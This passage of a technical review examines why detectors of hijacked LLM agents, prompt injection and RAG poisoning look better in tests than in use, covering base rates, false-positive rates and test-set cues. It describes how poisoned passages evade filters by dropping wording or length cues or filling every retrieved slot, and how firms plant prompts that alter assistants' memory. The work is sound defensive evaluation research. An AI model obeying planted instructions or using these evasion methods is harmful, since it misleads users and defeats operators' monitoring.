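Axelsson made up the attack rate and called his probabilities subjective, but his conclusion holds even if they are far off. If intruders were ten times as active, the site could accept about ten times the false-positive rate for the same precision. For half of the alarms to be real at a 1% false-positive rate, with 70% of intrusions caught, the site would need about 1,400 intrusions a day instead of two. Axelsson noted that a site attacked anywhere near that often would have more serious problems than its alarms. He also expected the base rate to fall over time, since faster computers would produce more records while intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

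The choice of unit is a more serious difficulty. Axelsson grouped all the records into tens, including the harmless ones, so the base rate didn't change. But a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten false alarms a day when applied to a million single records, and only one when applied to 100,000 events.

Suppose a detector evaluates each record separately and detects 70% of attack records. On an average day it flags 14 of the 20 attack records and ten harmless ones, for a precision of 58%. But the 14 true flags come from two intrusions. If the ten false flags are unrelated to one another, the reviewer has 12 matters to investigate, of which two, or 17%, are real. The relevant precision for the reviewer is measured in the units the reviewer investigates. The same problem arises with passages and retrieved sets.

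Larger units can also help. If the site has 24 users and the two intrusions affect different accounts, then two of the 24 user-days (one user's activity over one day) contain an attack, a base rate of 8%. A detector that caught 70% of the attacked user-days and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have a precision of 86%. This seems to remove the problem, since a false-alarm rate of 1% is far easier to achieve than one of 0.001%.

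How much easier the task is depends on how the detector decides. Each user-day contains about 42,000 records. If the detector flags a user-day whenever any record in it looks suspicious, it can wrongly flag only about one record in four million, which is stricter than Axelsson's original requirement. Judging whole days helps only if they provide evidence that single records don't, such as a gradual change in which files someone opens. The alarm may also arrive after the damage, and the officer still has to find the cause among about 42,000 records.

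Axelsson partly recognized this problem. He wrote that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and that an intruder using a stolen account might leave far more traces. He still thought his scenario suited brief attacks, which give the detector little history to work with. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* later named the unit of analysis and the base-rate fallacy as the two key obstacles. For fake video and voice calls, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes counting whole interactions instead of clips and reporting precision at a stated base rate.

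One can also object that a detector with low precision is sometimes still worth using. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2005) compares precision with other measures, including expected cost. *Learning to Live with False Alarms* (Drummond and Holte) judges a detector by how much it reduces costs compared with a trivial classifier, such as one that never raises an alarm.

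At Axelsson's site, a precision of 2% means 51 checks for each real intrusion. If a check takes ten minutes, finding one intrusion takes eight and a half hours, which is well worth it if an undetected intrusion would set the site back a week. But the day's 102 alarms would take 17 hours to check, and the site has one officer. Checking every alarm is therefore worthwhile only where there are enough people to do it and they examine the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, which is doubtful.

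### False-positive rates outside the laboratory

Results from Bayes' rule are only as reliable as the rates put into it. Axelsson noticed that when testers in the DARPA evaluation introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply but false-positive rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A detector that had learned too narrow a range of normal traffic would do well in such a test but raise many false alarms at a real site, where people keep doing new, harmless things.

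In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organizations used machine learning to find network intrusions when it had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation and text recognition. Those successes mostly come from a closed world, where the training examples cover the kinds of things the system will meet later. An anomaly detector, however, learns only from normal activity, and network traffic varies so much, even at a single site, that much of what differs from past traffic is harmless.

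Sommer and Paxson also stressed that mistakes have unusually serious consequences in this field. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also described a semantic gap, in which an alarm indicates that something is unusual but the analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, traced part of the difficulty to the field's origins. Dorothy Denning's influential 1987 paper described anomalies on a single computer, and researchers then applied her assumptions to whole networks almost unchanged.

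More recent security research has many of the same weaknesses. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In more than half, testing was at least partly confined to the laboratory, and more than half used performance measures that didn't suit the task. The study found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of the papers, but 77% of the papers' authors who responded to a survey agreed that it was frequent in the field.

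Arp and colleagues illustrate the fallacy with a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean items. With one attack per 100 clean items, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The detector looks almost perfect on the usual plot of detection rate against false-positive rate, because a false-positive rate of 1% is so close to zero. At Axelsson's site, only the first hundred-thousandth of the plot's width would be usable. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, so nearly all of it comes from thresholds that no operator could use. Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision together with the detection rate, and measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate that people could handle.

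Precision can also be misleading if the test contains too many attacks or unrepresentative clean items. Arp and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in the detection of malicious Android apps. One detector caught 96% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones came from Google's store, but 85% when both kinds came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features the detector relied on most to recognize a harmless app, so it had partly learned where the apps came from. A test of poisoned retrieval would have the same weakness if the clean passages came from Wikipedia and a language model had written all the poisoned ones.

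### Two measurements on AI systems

In 2026, two research groups measured how this affects detectors that protect language models. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by placing instructions in something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. The detectors read the record of each finished session and flag the session if it looks hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues also audited 11 earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples in those evaluations, and none of them had varied that share.

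One of their own detectors is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which uses the tools that the agent called and features such as the length of the session. They trained and tested it on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, and set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.879. On the test sessions, it caught 77.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the clean sessions. About half of the test sessions contained an attack, and in that mixture roughly 80% of its alarms were real. Abbasi and colleagues then calculated the precision if 2% of sessions were attacked:

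(0.771 × 0.02) / (0.771 × 0.02 + 0.192 × 0.98) ≈ 0.076.

If 2% of sessions were attacked, the detector would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of those would be real attacks, which is 12.2 false alarms for each true one. If one session in a thousand were attacked, precision would be 0.4%. A small neural network that also uses the order of the tool calls had a modestly higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision at the 2% attack rate was 23.8%, because it wrongly flagged only 4.5% of clean sessions. It also caught fewer attacks, 68.2%.

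A third detector, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 clean test sessions, but it had mostly learned the templates used to generate the artificial data. On AgentDojo, a different collection of sessions, it ranked attacks barely better than chance. The 825 clean sessions are also too few to confirm a very low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of clean sessions would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean items with no false alarms.

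In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Their most accurate detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. They calculated the precision that this detector and a smaller model, DistilBERT, would have at different base rates.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision, DeBERTa | Precision, DistilBERT |
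|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The detectors don't change from row to row. The DeBERTa figures all imply a D/F of about 75, so the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a clean prompt. It therefore raises about eight true alarms for each false one when there are nine clean prompts per attack, but about 13 false alarms for each true one when there are 999. In both studies the researchers chose the base rates rather than observing them in real use, so the figures show how sensitive precision is to the base rate, not what any operator has experienced. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) similarly found that detectors of covert manipulation in chatbot answers are impractical at low base rates unless false positives are extremely rare.

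### Which clean items the detector sees

Bayes' rule uses a single false-positive rate, but a detector makes more mistakes on some kinds of clean items than on others. If a share h of the clean items is hard to tell from attacks, the overall rate is

F = h × F_hard + (1 − h) × F_ordinary.

Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions and 38.7% of hard ones, which made up 27% of the clean test sessions. With the threshold fixed and attacks at 2% of sessions, precision would be 11.7% if every clean session were ordinary, 7.6% with the test's mixture and 3.9% if every clean session were hard.

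With the test's mixture of clean sessions, the share of attacked sessions would have to rise from about 1% to 3.2% to raise precision by the same factor of three, from 3.9% to 11.7%. An operator who knew the attack rate exactly could therefore still be wrong about precision by a factor of three. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that a precision figure means little unless researchers describe the clean cases behind it.

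The difference was even larger in PIDS-Bench. The DeBERTa detector wrongly flagged about 1.2% of ordinary clean prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that were about subjects such as security or writing instructions. One such prompt might ask for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to stress the detectors and warn against treating 31% as a rate to expect in use. But if such prompts made up just 5% of an operator's clean traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.8%. With one attack in 100 prompts and a detection rate of 98%, precision would fall from about 44% to 26%.

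Raising the threshold didn't solve this. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The DeBERTa detector's lowest rate was about 23%. It scored many harmless prompts as high as real attacks, so any threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let attacks through.

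## How do the detectors perform at the settings they would run at?

A detector's false-positive rate largely determines whether its alarms are worth reading, but papers on poisoning defenses often leave it out. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations in October 2026 and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use. Most evaluations focus on how far a defense lowers the attack success rate. A filter can lower that rate by deleting most of what the system retrieves, so a lower rate doesn't show how many clean passages the filter also deleted.

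### Intended and measured false-positive rates

Kumar and Sahaym ran the main published detectors on one shared set of retrieved passages. They used four corpora of real documents: Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each corpus held between 21,000 and 34,000 documents. They tested 40 questions per corpus, retrieved ten passages for each and added five PoisonedRAG passages per question.

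The table gives averages over the four corpora. Among the detectors, DRS (directional relative shift) resembles the Mahalanobis distance and flags embeddings that deviate in directions where clean ones barely vary. The near-duplicate filter removes passages that are almost copies of one another. The contradiction check keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other.

| Detector | Intended false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate | Miss rate |
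|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 0.3% | 65% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Near-duplicate filter | None stated | 3.9% | 58% |
| RAGDefender | None stated | 5.7% | 12% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | None stated | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Contradiction check | None stated | 42.0% | 92% |

RAGuard flagged about 10% of clean passages, as its thresholds were set to do, and caught most of the poisoned ones. That false-alarm rate is high for a filter applied to every passage. If the errors were independent, RAGuard would remove at least one passage from 64% of clean sets of ten. The perplexity filter kept its false-alarm rate below the target but missed about two thirds of the poisoned passages. DRS flagged ten times as many clean passages as intended, and was only about twice as likely to flag a poisoned passage as a clean one.

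The contradiction check did worse than random removal, since it removed 42% of the clean passages and 8% of the poisoned ones. This is likely because the five poisoned passages all gave the same false answer while the clean ones covered different points, so the poisoned passages would often form the largest consistent group.

The accuracy of a threshold set at the 99th percentile of clean scores depends on the sample. For the perplexity filter, the sample was at most 200 clean passages from 20 questions, so the 99th percentile was the second-highest score. Even if those passages were independent, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere between 0.1% and 2.8%. An operator who wants to hold the rate at 0.1% needs a far larger sample.

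In an earlier draft by Kumar and Sahaym, DRS flagged between 52% and 98% of clean passages, depending on the corpus. DRS estimates how clean embeddings vary in each of 384 dimensions, but they had fitted it on only 199 clean passages. With fewer passages than dimensions, some directions appear to have no variation, so almost any new passage looks extreme in them. They traced the fault to their own setup and refitted DRS on a larger sample, which produced the 10.3% in the table. The remaining gap between 1% and 10.3% may exist because passages retrieved for 20 questions cover only a few subjects, and the 40 test questions brought in others.

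The measured rates are imprecise. About half of the 400 passages in each test were clean, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% means the detector wrongly flagged one passage. Kumar and Sahaym also used a single retriever and rewrote most of the detectors from their published descriptions. Their version of RAGuard missed 19% of the poison on Natural Questions, compared with 3.8% in the original RAGuard paper. Some of that difference may come from the rewriting.

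### Different documents, different error rates

The averages conceal large differences between corpora. Each cell below gives the miss rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% / 0.5% | 6% / 0% | 100% / 0.5% | 55% / 0% |
| RAGuard | 19% / 6.5% | 0% / 11.5% | 15% / 10.4% | 8% / 10.8% |
| DRS | 85% / 15.4% | 70% / 3.5% | 83% / 9.4% | 82% / 12.8% |
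| RAGDefender | 5% / 2.5% | 0% / 5.5% | 8% / 11.9% | 34% / 2.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 0% / 1.4% | 1% / 66.5% | 0% / 14.7% |

TrustRAG's first stage caught every poisoned passage among medical abstracts and wrongly removed only 1.4% of clean ones. On financial reports, it wrongly removed two thirds of the clean passages. It applies the same similarity cutoffs to every corpus, and financial reports probably repeat enough standard wording to exceed them. A bank that chose TrustRAG because of the medical result would lose most of its clean passages.

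The perplexity filter did well on medical text because Kumar and Sahaym generated that poison themselves from a template, and they concede that their text is easier for a perplexity filter to spot than the original PoisonedRAG attack's. Only the Wikipedia test used passages written by PoisonedRAG's creators, and the filter missed all of them. Even with a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of clean passages, it missed 81% of that poison.

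A larger, earlier set of tests supports this. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors against 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten enlarged versions of them. On the five standard sets, the perplexity filter and a filter for unusually long embeddings each missed at least 98% of the passages from PoisonedRAG's black-box attack. Their false-positive rates were at or near zero, mainly because they flagged almost nothing. With the perplexity filter in place, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 62% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the variety of the documents, which makes it hard to find a threshold that separates poisoned passages from unusual but legitimate text.

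Some figures in the benchmark are unusable. For one attack on HotpotQA, the perplexity filter's reported accuracy of 1%, miss rate of 1% and false-positive rate of zero cannot all be correct. The figures for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack are consistent with one another.

TrustRAG's false-positive rates in the benchmark also need to be read with care. The listed rate on Natural Questions under that attack is 3%, but TrustRAG must have removed about a quarter of the clean passages. Only about 4% of the retrieved passages were clean, and TrustRAG misclassified about 1% of all passages while missing almost no poison. The 3% figure would make sense if Zhang and colleagues averaged over questions and counted a set with no clean passages as having no false positives.

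The results for Phantom, one of the 13 attacks, provide a check on this estimate. Phantom's passages were never retrieved on the standard datasets, so TrustRAG was filtering only clean passages. It removed 26% of them on Natural Questions, 31% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS MARCO. The 26% is close to the estimate above, although the questions in that test contained an added trigger phrase, which may have affected what the retriever found.

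The benchmark's figure is also well above the 14.9% that Kumar and Sahaym measured on Natural Questions. Their clean passages were retrieved alongside poisoned ones, which gave TrustRAG's clustering an obvious group to remove. In a working system, nearly every retrieved set would contain no poison, so the benchmark's figure is probably the better guide to what an operator would see. TrustRAG's false positives also lowered answer accuracy on Natural Questions, from 99% to 82% when no poison was retrieved.

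In the enlarged datasets, Zhang and colleagues added five or 30 extra passages supporting the correct answer to each target question. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with five extra passages and to 3% with 30. But TrustRAG's false-positive rate rose to between 46% and 100% across these datasets, because correct passages that agree with each other look much like poisoned ones. TrustRAG often removed everything the system had retrieved. This is close to a worst case, since a language model wrote all the additions in a format similar to that of the poison. Honest sources also repeat each other, for instance when many sites copy the same press release, but usually less uniformly.

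Detectors that read the model's internal activity vary too. The appendix to the Attention-Variance Filter paper reports false-positive rates from 5% to 45%, according to the survey by Kumar and Sahaym. That range is consistent with tests by Choudhary and colleagues, in which an average of 24% of clean sets lost a passage. An operator who knew only the average could plan for about half as many false alarms as the filter would raise on some material.

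### Superficial cues in the test sets

Even an accurately measured detection rate can mislead if the poison in the test is unusually easy to recognize. Kumar and Sahaym found that many test sets contain superficial cues, which come from how researchers built the poison and have nothing to do with whether it is false. One cue is wording that results from how PoisonedRAG's released code assembles its passages. Another is length, because poisoned passages are often much shorter or longer than the clean ones.

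Of the 21 evaluations surveyed, at least eight used poison with the wording cue. Five others used poison that stood out through its length or repetition. Two used poison without the wording cue, and the remaining six were published with too little detail to tell.

Kumar and Sahaym built two deliberately crude rules, each using a single feature, to find out how much a cue could account for. On the Wikipedia corpus, the rule for the wording cue caught all the poison and wrongly flagged 2.5% of clean passages. RAGuard, which uses two kinds of evidence and three tests, caught less of the poison and wrongly flagged more clean passages. On medical abstracts, a rule based only on length made no mistakes. When a rule this simple gets a near-perfect score, a similar score from a detector on the same test is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the cue.

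They then removed the wording cue from the original PoisonedRAG passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still fetched 93% of the edited passages for their target questions, although that share would probably be lower in a corpus of millions of passages. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%, so an operator tracking only alarms on clean text would not have noticed the failure. The drop fits RAGuard's design, because RAGuard looks for passages that resemble the question too closely or whose two halves differ in style.

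RAGDefender and TrustRAG held up better without the wording cue because they compare passages with one another. RAGDefender's miss rate rose from 4.5% to 17.2%, and its false-positive rate from 2.5% to 11.7%. TrustRAG's miss rate rose from zero to 7%. PoisonedRAG's five passages are still similar to one another without the cue, so the test provides little evidence of how either detector would handle a single poisoned passage.

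Kumar and Sahaym also ran the developers' released code for these two filters, so the results don't depend on how faithfully they rewrote the detectors. On sets of ten passages, the released TrustRAG code removed 99.6% of the original poison and 12.2% of the clean passages, close to the figures for the rewritten version.

They then gave the filters only the five passages that the retriever ranked highest, as the developers' own programs do. For 86 of 100 questions, all five were poisoned. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poison, but for 84 questions it removed every passage and left the model with none, so the high removal rate doesn't show that it filters precisely. Only about 21 of the 500 passages were clean, so the false-positive rate, measured at 9.5% in this test, could be anywhere from zero to 29%.

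The wording cue affects the retriever as well as the detector. Without it, an average of 2.4 of the top five passages were poisoned, down from 4.8. TrustRAG's removal rate fell to 85%, and RAGDefender's fell from 71% to 60%. RAGDefender removed about a quarter of the clean passages with or without the cue.

Kumar and Sahaym propose that such cues can be used to predict, before running any detector, which corpora will produce near-perfect results, but they have only four corpora as evidence. For individual combinations of corpus, attack and detector, the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases. The cues help explain why a whole test is easy, but they predict poorly which detector will fail when the cues disappear.

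### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a detector raises an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold. A change in the poison can push every score below the threshold without changing their order.

Suppose a detector flags anything that scores above 0.5. In testing, clean passages score below 0.02 and poisoned ones above 0.95. Later, new poisoned passages lack one of the cues the detector relied on, and they score between 0.05 and 0.10. Every poisoned passage still ranks above every clean one, so AUROC is 1 in both cases. But no passage reaches 0.5, so the miss rate goes from zero to 100%. A threshold of 0.03 would catch all the poison, but the operator has no reason to lower it, because the only visible sign of the failure is that the detector raises no alarms.

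Kumar and Sahaym trained a scorer that made no errors on medical abstracts while the poison was unusually short. When they padded the poisoned passages to a normal length with filler, AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the miss rate at the scorer's own threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. The share of the planted poison that reached the model rose from zero to 94%. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, the scorer would have missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones.

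The scorer had learned to treat shortness as a sign of poison, so it scored longer passages as safe. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without information about length, the miss rate in that test fell to 2.6%. A gradient-boosted tree given the same features, including length, missed nothing. The collapse was therefore a fault of one model, but AUROC alone would have given an operator little warning of it.

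TrustRAG's first stage also went from missing none of the poison to missing 82.7% of it after the change in length. It produces no score, so there is no ranking to examine. When the extra length came from ordinary prose, RAGuard missed 52% of the poison and the perplexity filter missed 36%, but neither missed any when it came from meaningless text. Kumar and Sahaym had originally presented the perplexity result as their main finding and withdrew it after this check.

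If the scorer still tends to rank poisoned passages as more anomalous than clean ones, an operator can recover part of the loss by resetting the threshold from the scores of clean passages. In one such test, this cut the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and added about 1.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Lowering the miss rate further would mean accepting more false alarms. A new threshold can't help if the scorer no longer ranks the two groups differently. With both the wording and length cues removed from the medical poison, the scorer's AUROC was 0.503, about the same as guessing. However, removing both cues also took away most of the attack's reach, since the retriever then fetched only 18% of the poisoned passages for their targets.

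RAGuard's result on the Wikipedia corpus is one of the more serious failures. Its AUROC of 0.758 is better than guessing, but if it were set to flag 5% of clean passages, it would miss 80% of the poisoned ones.

Easy test sets also give operators little basis for choosing a threshold. When a cue drives all the scores toward zero or one, nearly any threshold in between gives the same result, so the test doesn't show how a stricter or looser one would affect false alarms and missed poisoned passages. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold for their scorer across 26 combinations of corpus and attack. In 12 of them, all three made identical decisions on every passage.

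### One poisoned passage or five

Detectors can also fail when the amount of poison changes, even if its wording stays the same. Dahal and Xiong tested monitors that flag a large gap between the retriever's top two similarity scores or a wide spread across its top five. When either raises an alarm, the system declines to answer. They set each threshold on 500 clean questions so that 1% of clean sets would exceed it, then kept it fixed.

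| Questions and attack | Successful attacks | Stopped by the gap monitor | Stopped by the spread monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one poisoned passage | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| HotpotQA, five poisoned passages | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, one poisoned passage | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Natural Questions, five poisoned passages | 92 | 1 | 1 |

These counts are out of 100 questions in each setting. They rely on string matching, so they include some answers that only mention the false claim, but that can't explain the fall from 59 to zero.

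Both monitors measure contrast among the retrieved passages, which disappears when all of them are poisoned. With five poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, every retrieved set was entirely poisoned, and AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Even when Dahal and Xiong set thresholds that allowed a 20% false-positive rate, no detector they tried stopped more than four of the 96 attacks.

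PoisonedRAG normally uses five poisoned passages per question, so the monitors failed against the standard form of the attack. A test with one poisoned passage would have made the problem look nearly solved at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Dahal and Xiong tried four other detectors on the same sets. Three treat the passages as a network linked by similarity, and one flags sets whose lowest score is unusually small. With one poisoned passage, none of the four stopped more than nine of the 60 attacks, even at a 20% false-positive rate. With five, the lowest-score detector had an AUROC of zero, meaning it ranked every poisoned set as more normal than every clean one. Reversing its rule would have separated the two perfectly, because all-poison sets have unusually high lowest scores. Dahal and Xiong declined to reverse it because that would have meant choosing the rule after seeing the attack.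 The result still shows that the scores contained usable evidence and that the detector's definition of "anomalous" was wrong for this case.

The collapse persisted when Dahal and Xiong changed other parts of the system. With Mistral-7B writing the answers instead of Llama-3-8B, the gap monitor stopped 78 of 80 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one poisoned passage and none of 100 with five. They also checked whether poisoned passages stood out only because the software handled longer text differently. After they applied the same length limit to all passages and normalized the embeddings, the monitor stopped 61 of 63 attacks with one poisoned passage and none of 97 with five.

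The false-positive rate in these HotpotQA tests was 0.5 to 1.0%, in line with the target. But the tests used only 200 clean questions, so this amounts to one or two false alarms and is also compatible with a true rate of 3%. The main results also come from one retriever, Contriever. In a small test with another retriever, BGE, each attack planted a single passage meant to work in combination with honest ones. No detector stopped any of the 18 attacks that succeeded, so a single poisoned passage does not always stand out.

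TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of the full system, including the stage that compares the retrieved text with the model's own knowledge. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, it reduced the number of answers containing the attacker's text from 96 to 32. With one poisoned passage, the number stayed at 60 because TrustRAG prevented 20 such answers but introduced 20 new ones.

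The researchers read all 40 of the changed answers and found that TrustRAG had prevented the false claim in 16 and introduced it in six. Another 14 had been counted as introducing the claim, but in those the model mentioned it in order to question it. When a second model judged the answers, the number endorsing the false claim fell from 35 to 11 with TrustRAG. TrustRAG therefore helps against a single passage, though it sometimes creates an error. Its effect on ordinary questions is still unclear. The judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 when there was no defense.

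Detection rates measured by passage can also overstate the protection a filter gives, because a single missed passage can be enough for an attack to succeed. Dahal and Xiong took the successful attacks with five poisoned passages and reran each question with one poisoned passage at a time. In all 96 HotpotQA cases and 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases, at least one of the passages could put the attacker's text in the answer on its own. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on the original top five, RAGDefender's released code removed 71% of the poison but left an average of 1.4 poisoned passages per question, often with no honest passages beside them.

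## What share of alarms would be real in a working system?

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on a detector's detection rate, its false-positive rate and the share of material that is poisoned, called the base rate. Published tests measure the first two, but no operator of a RAG system appears to have published its base rate. Researchers' counts of planted instructions on the web and false claims in chatbot answers suggest a range for it. In three hypothetical workloads within or near that range, between 0.02% and 9% of alarms would be real for a detector that catches 98% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean items.

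### Planted text on the public web

The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The study searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Two reviewers sorted the matches, treating near-identical ones as a group, and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, spread over 285 of the 24.8 million sites.

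Most of these instructions wouldn't poison an answer. Many tell AI crawlers not to reuse a site's content, try to make bots reveal themselves, or just ask for random numbers. The closest to poisoning are those that promote a product, demand a citation or ask for a good review. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on 1,257 pages, some of which came from two smaller data sources, so the rate in Common Crawl is at most about one page in a million. Models also rarely followed planted instructions. In 5,200 trials with instructions of all kinds, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

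One operator's base rate can be far from the average for the whole web. About 2,060 of the 9,676 pages are on 25 sites that host other people's content, such as job postings. An operator who indexes one of those sites could have a base rate much higher than eight in a million, while most other operators would have none of these pages. The count also leaves out false facts, because a made-up bankruptcy described in ordinary prose contains none of the 3,963 phrases. The rate for all poisoned passages could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for planted instructions.

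The phrase search is a detector too. It flagged 20,350 pages, and the reviewers confirmed 48% of them. The other 10,674 were mostly tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection. That is about one false alarm per 112,000 pages searched, close to the rate Axelsson thought intrusion detection needed. A very low false-positive rate is therefore achievable on real web text, at least when the software looks for exact phrases. Nobody knows how many planted instructions the search missed, since the team read only the pages that matched. Precision also depends on whether we count pages or sites. The search flagged 999 sites, and the reviewers confirmed 285, or 29%.

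Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and also found that most matches were harmless. Its analysts had to filter the matches with a language model and then review them by hand to find the real cases. Malicious instructions became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count that would let us calculate a base rate. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year, which would raise a base rate of one malicious page in a million to only three in a million.

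Propaganda sites publish on a larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages came from a single crawl, they would be only about 20 of every million items in it.

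Some planted pages never reach an archive in readable form. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media content, loads its articles with scripts that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so DFRLab found empty pages. An operator can block a known network by its domain names without an anomaly detector. A detector would be more useful against sources that nobody has identified yet, which none of these counts include.

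### False claims in chatbot answers

A retriever picks passages to fit the question, so the share of poisoned answers can differ from the share of poisoned pages in the corpus. Researchers find planted material far more often when they ask about subjects that propagandists write about. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network. The Decoder reports that the chatbots accepted the false stories 33.5% of the time and identified them as disinformation 48.2%.

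A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate of support for false claims. In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four mentioned a Pravda site, and four of those used it as support. The researchers argue that NewsGuard chose obscure prompts designed to evade the chatbots' safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

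In the second audit, nearly all mentions of Pravda sites came in response to questions about narrow claims that mainstream news outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and think they explain the results better than a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots does. Either way, these questions are difficult for a monitor that compares retrieved passages with one another, because there may be few honest passages on the subject.

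Chatbots cite state-attributed or sanctioned outlets more often than they give false answers. Maristany de las Casas (2025) found in *Talking points* that almost one fifth of chatbot answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that chatbots such as Gemini were citing an outlet under EU sanctions. An answer can cite such an outlet to dispute it, so these findings don't show how often poisoning succeeds.

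The researchers chose the questions, so none of these percentages is a base rate. Converting them to base rates requires knowing what share of ordinary questions touch on such claims, which only the chatbot companies could measure. If the share were one in 1,000, then 100 out of 100,000 answers would be about a planted claim. About five of those would repeat the claim at the lower audit's rate, and 34 at NewsGuard's. The guess of one in 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the audits may also include errors that the models would have made without any planted text.

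### Companies that plant text

Some businesses manipulate AI assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses that told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons offering to summarize a page. These prompts change the assistant's memory, not a retrieval corpus. Microsoft also doesn't say how many links it examined, so we can't calculate a rate.

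Chinese marketing firms target retrieval directly. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes firms that mass-produce reviews and invent experts, then publish this material where chatbots are likely to retrieve it. A smart wristband that doesn't exist ended up on AI recommendation lists. An industry representative told the newspaper that such firms question the chatbot before and after their work, and consider the job basically done when the client's brand appears in the answer. The trade continued after journalists exposed it in March 2026, and the publicity made more people aware of it.

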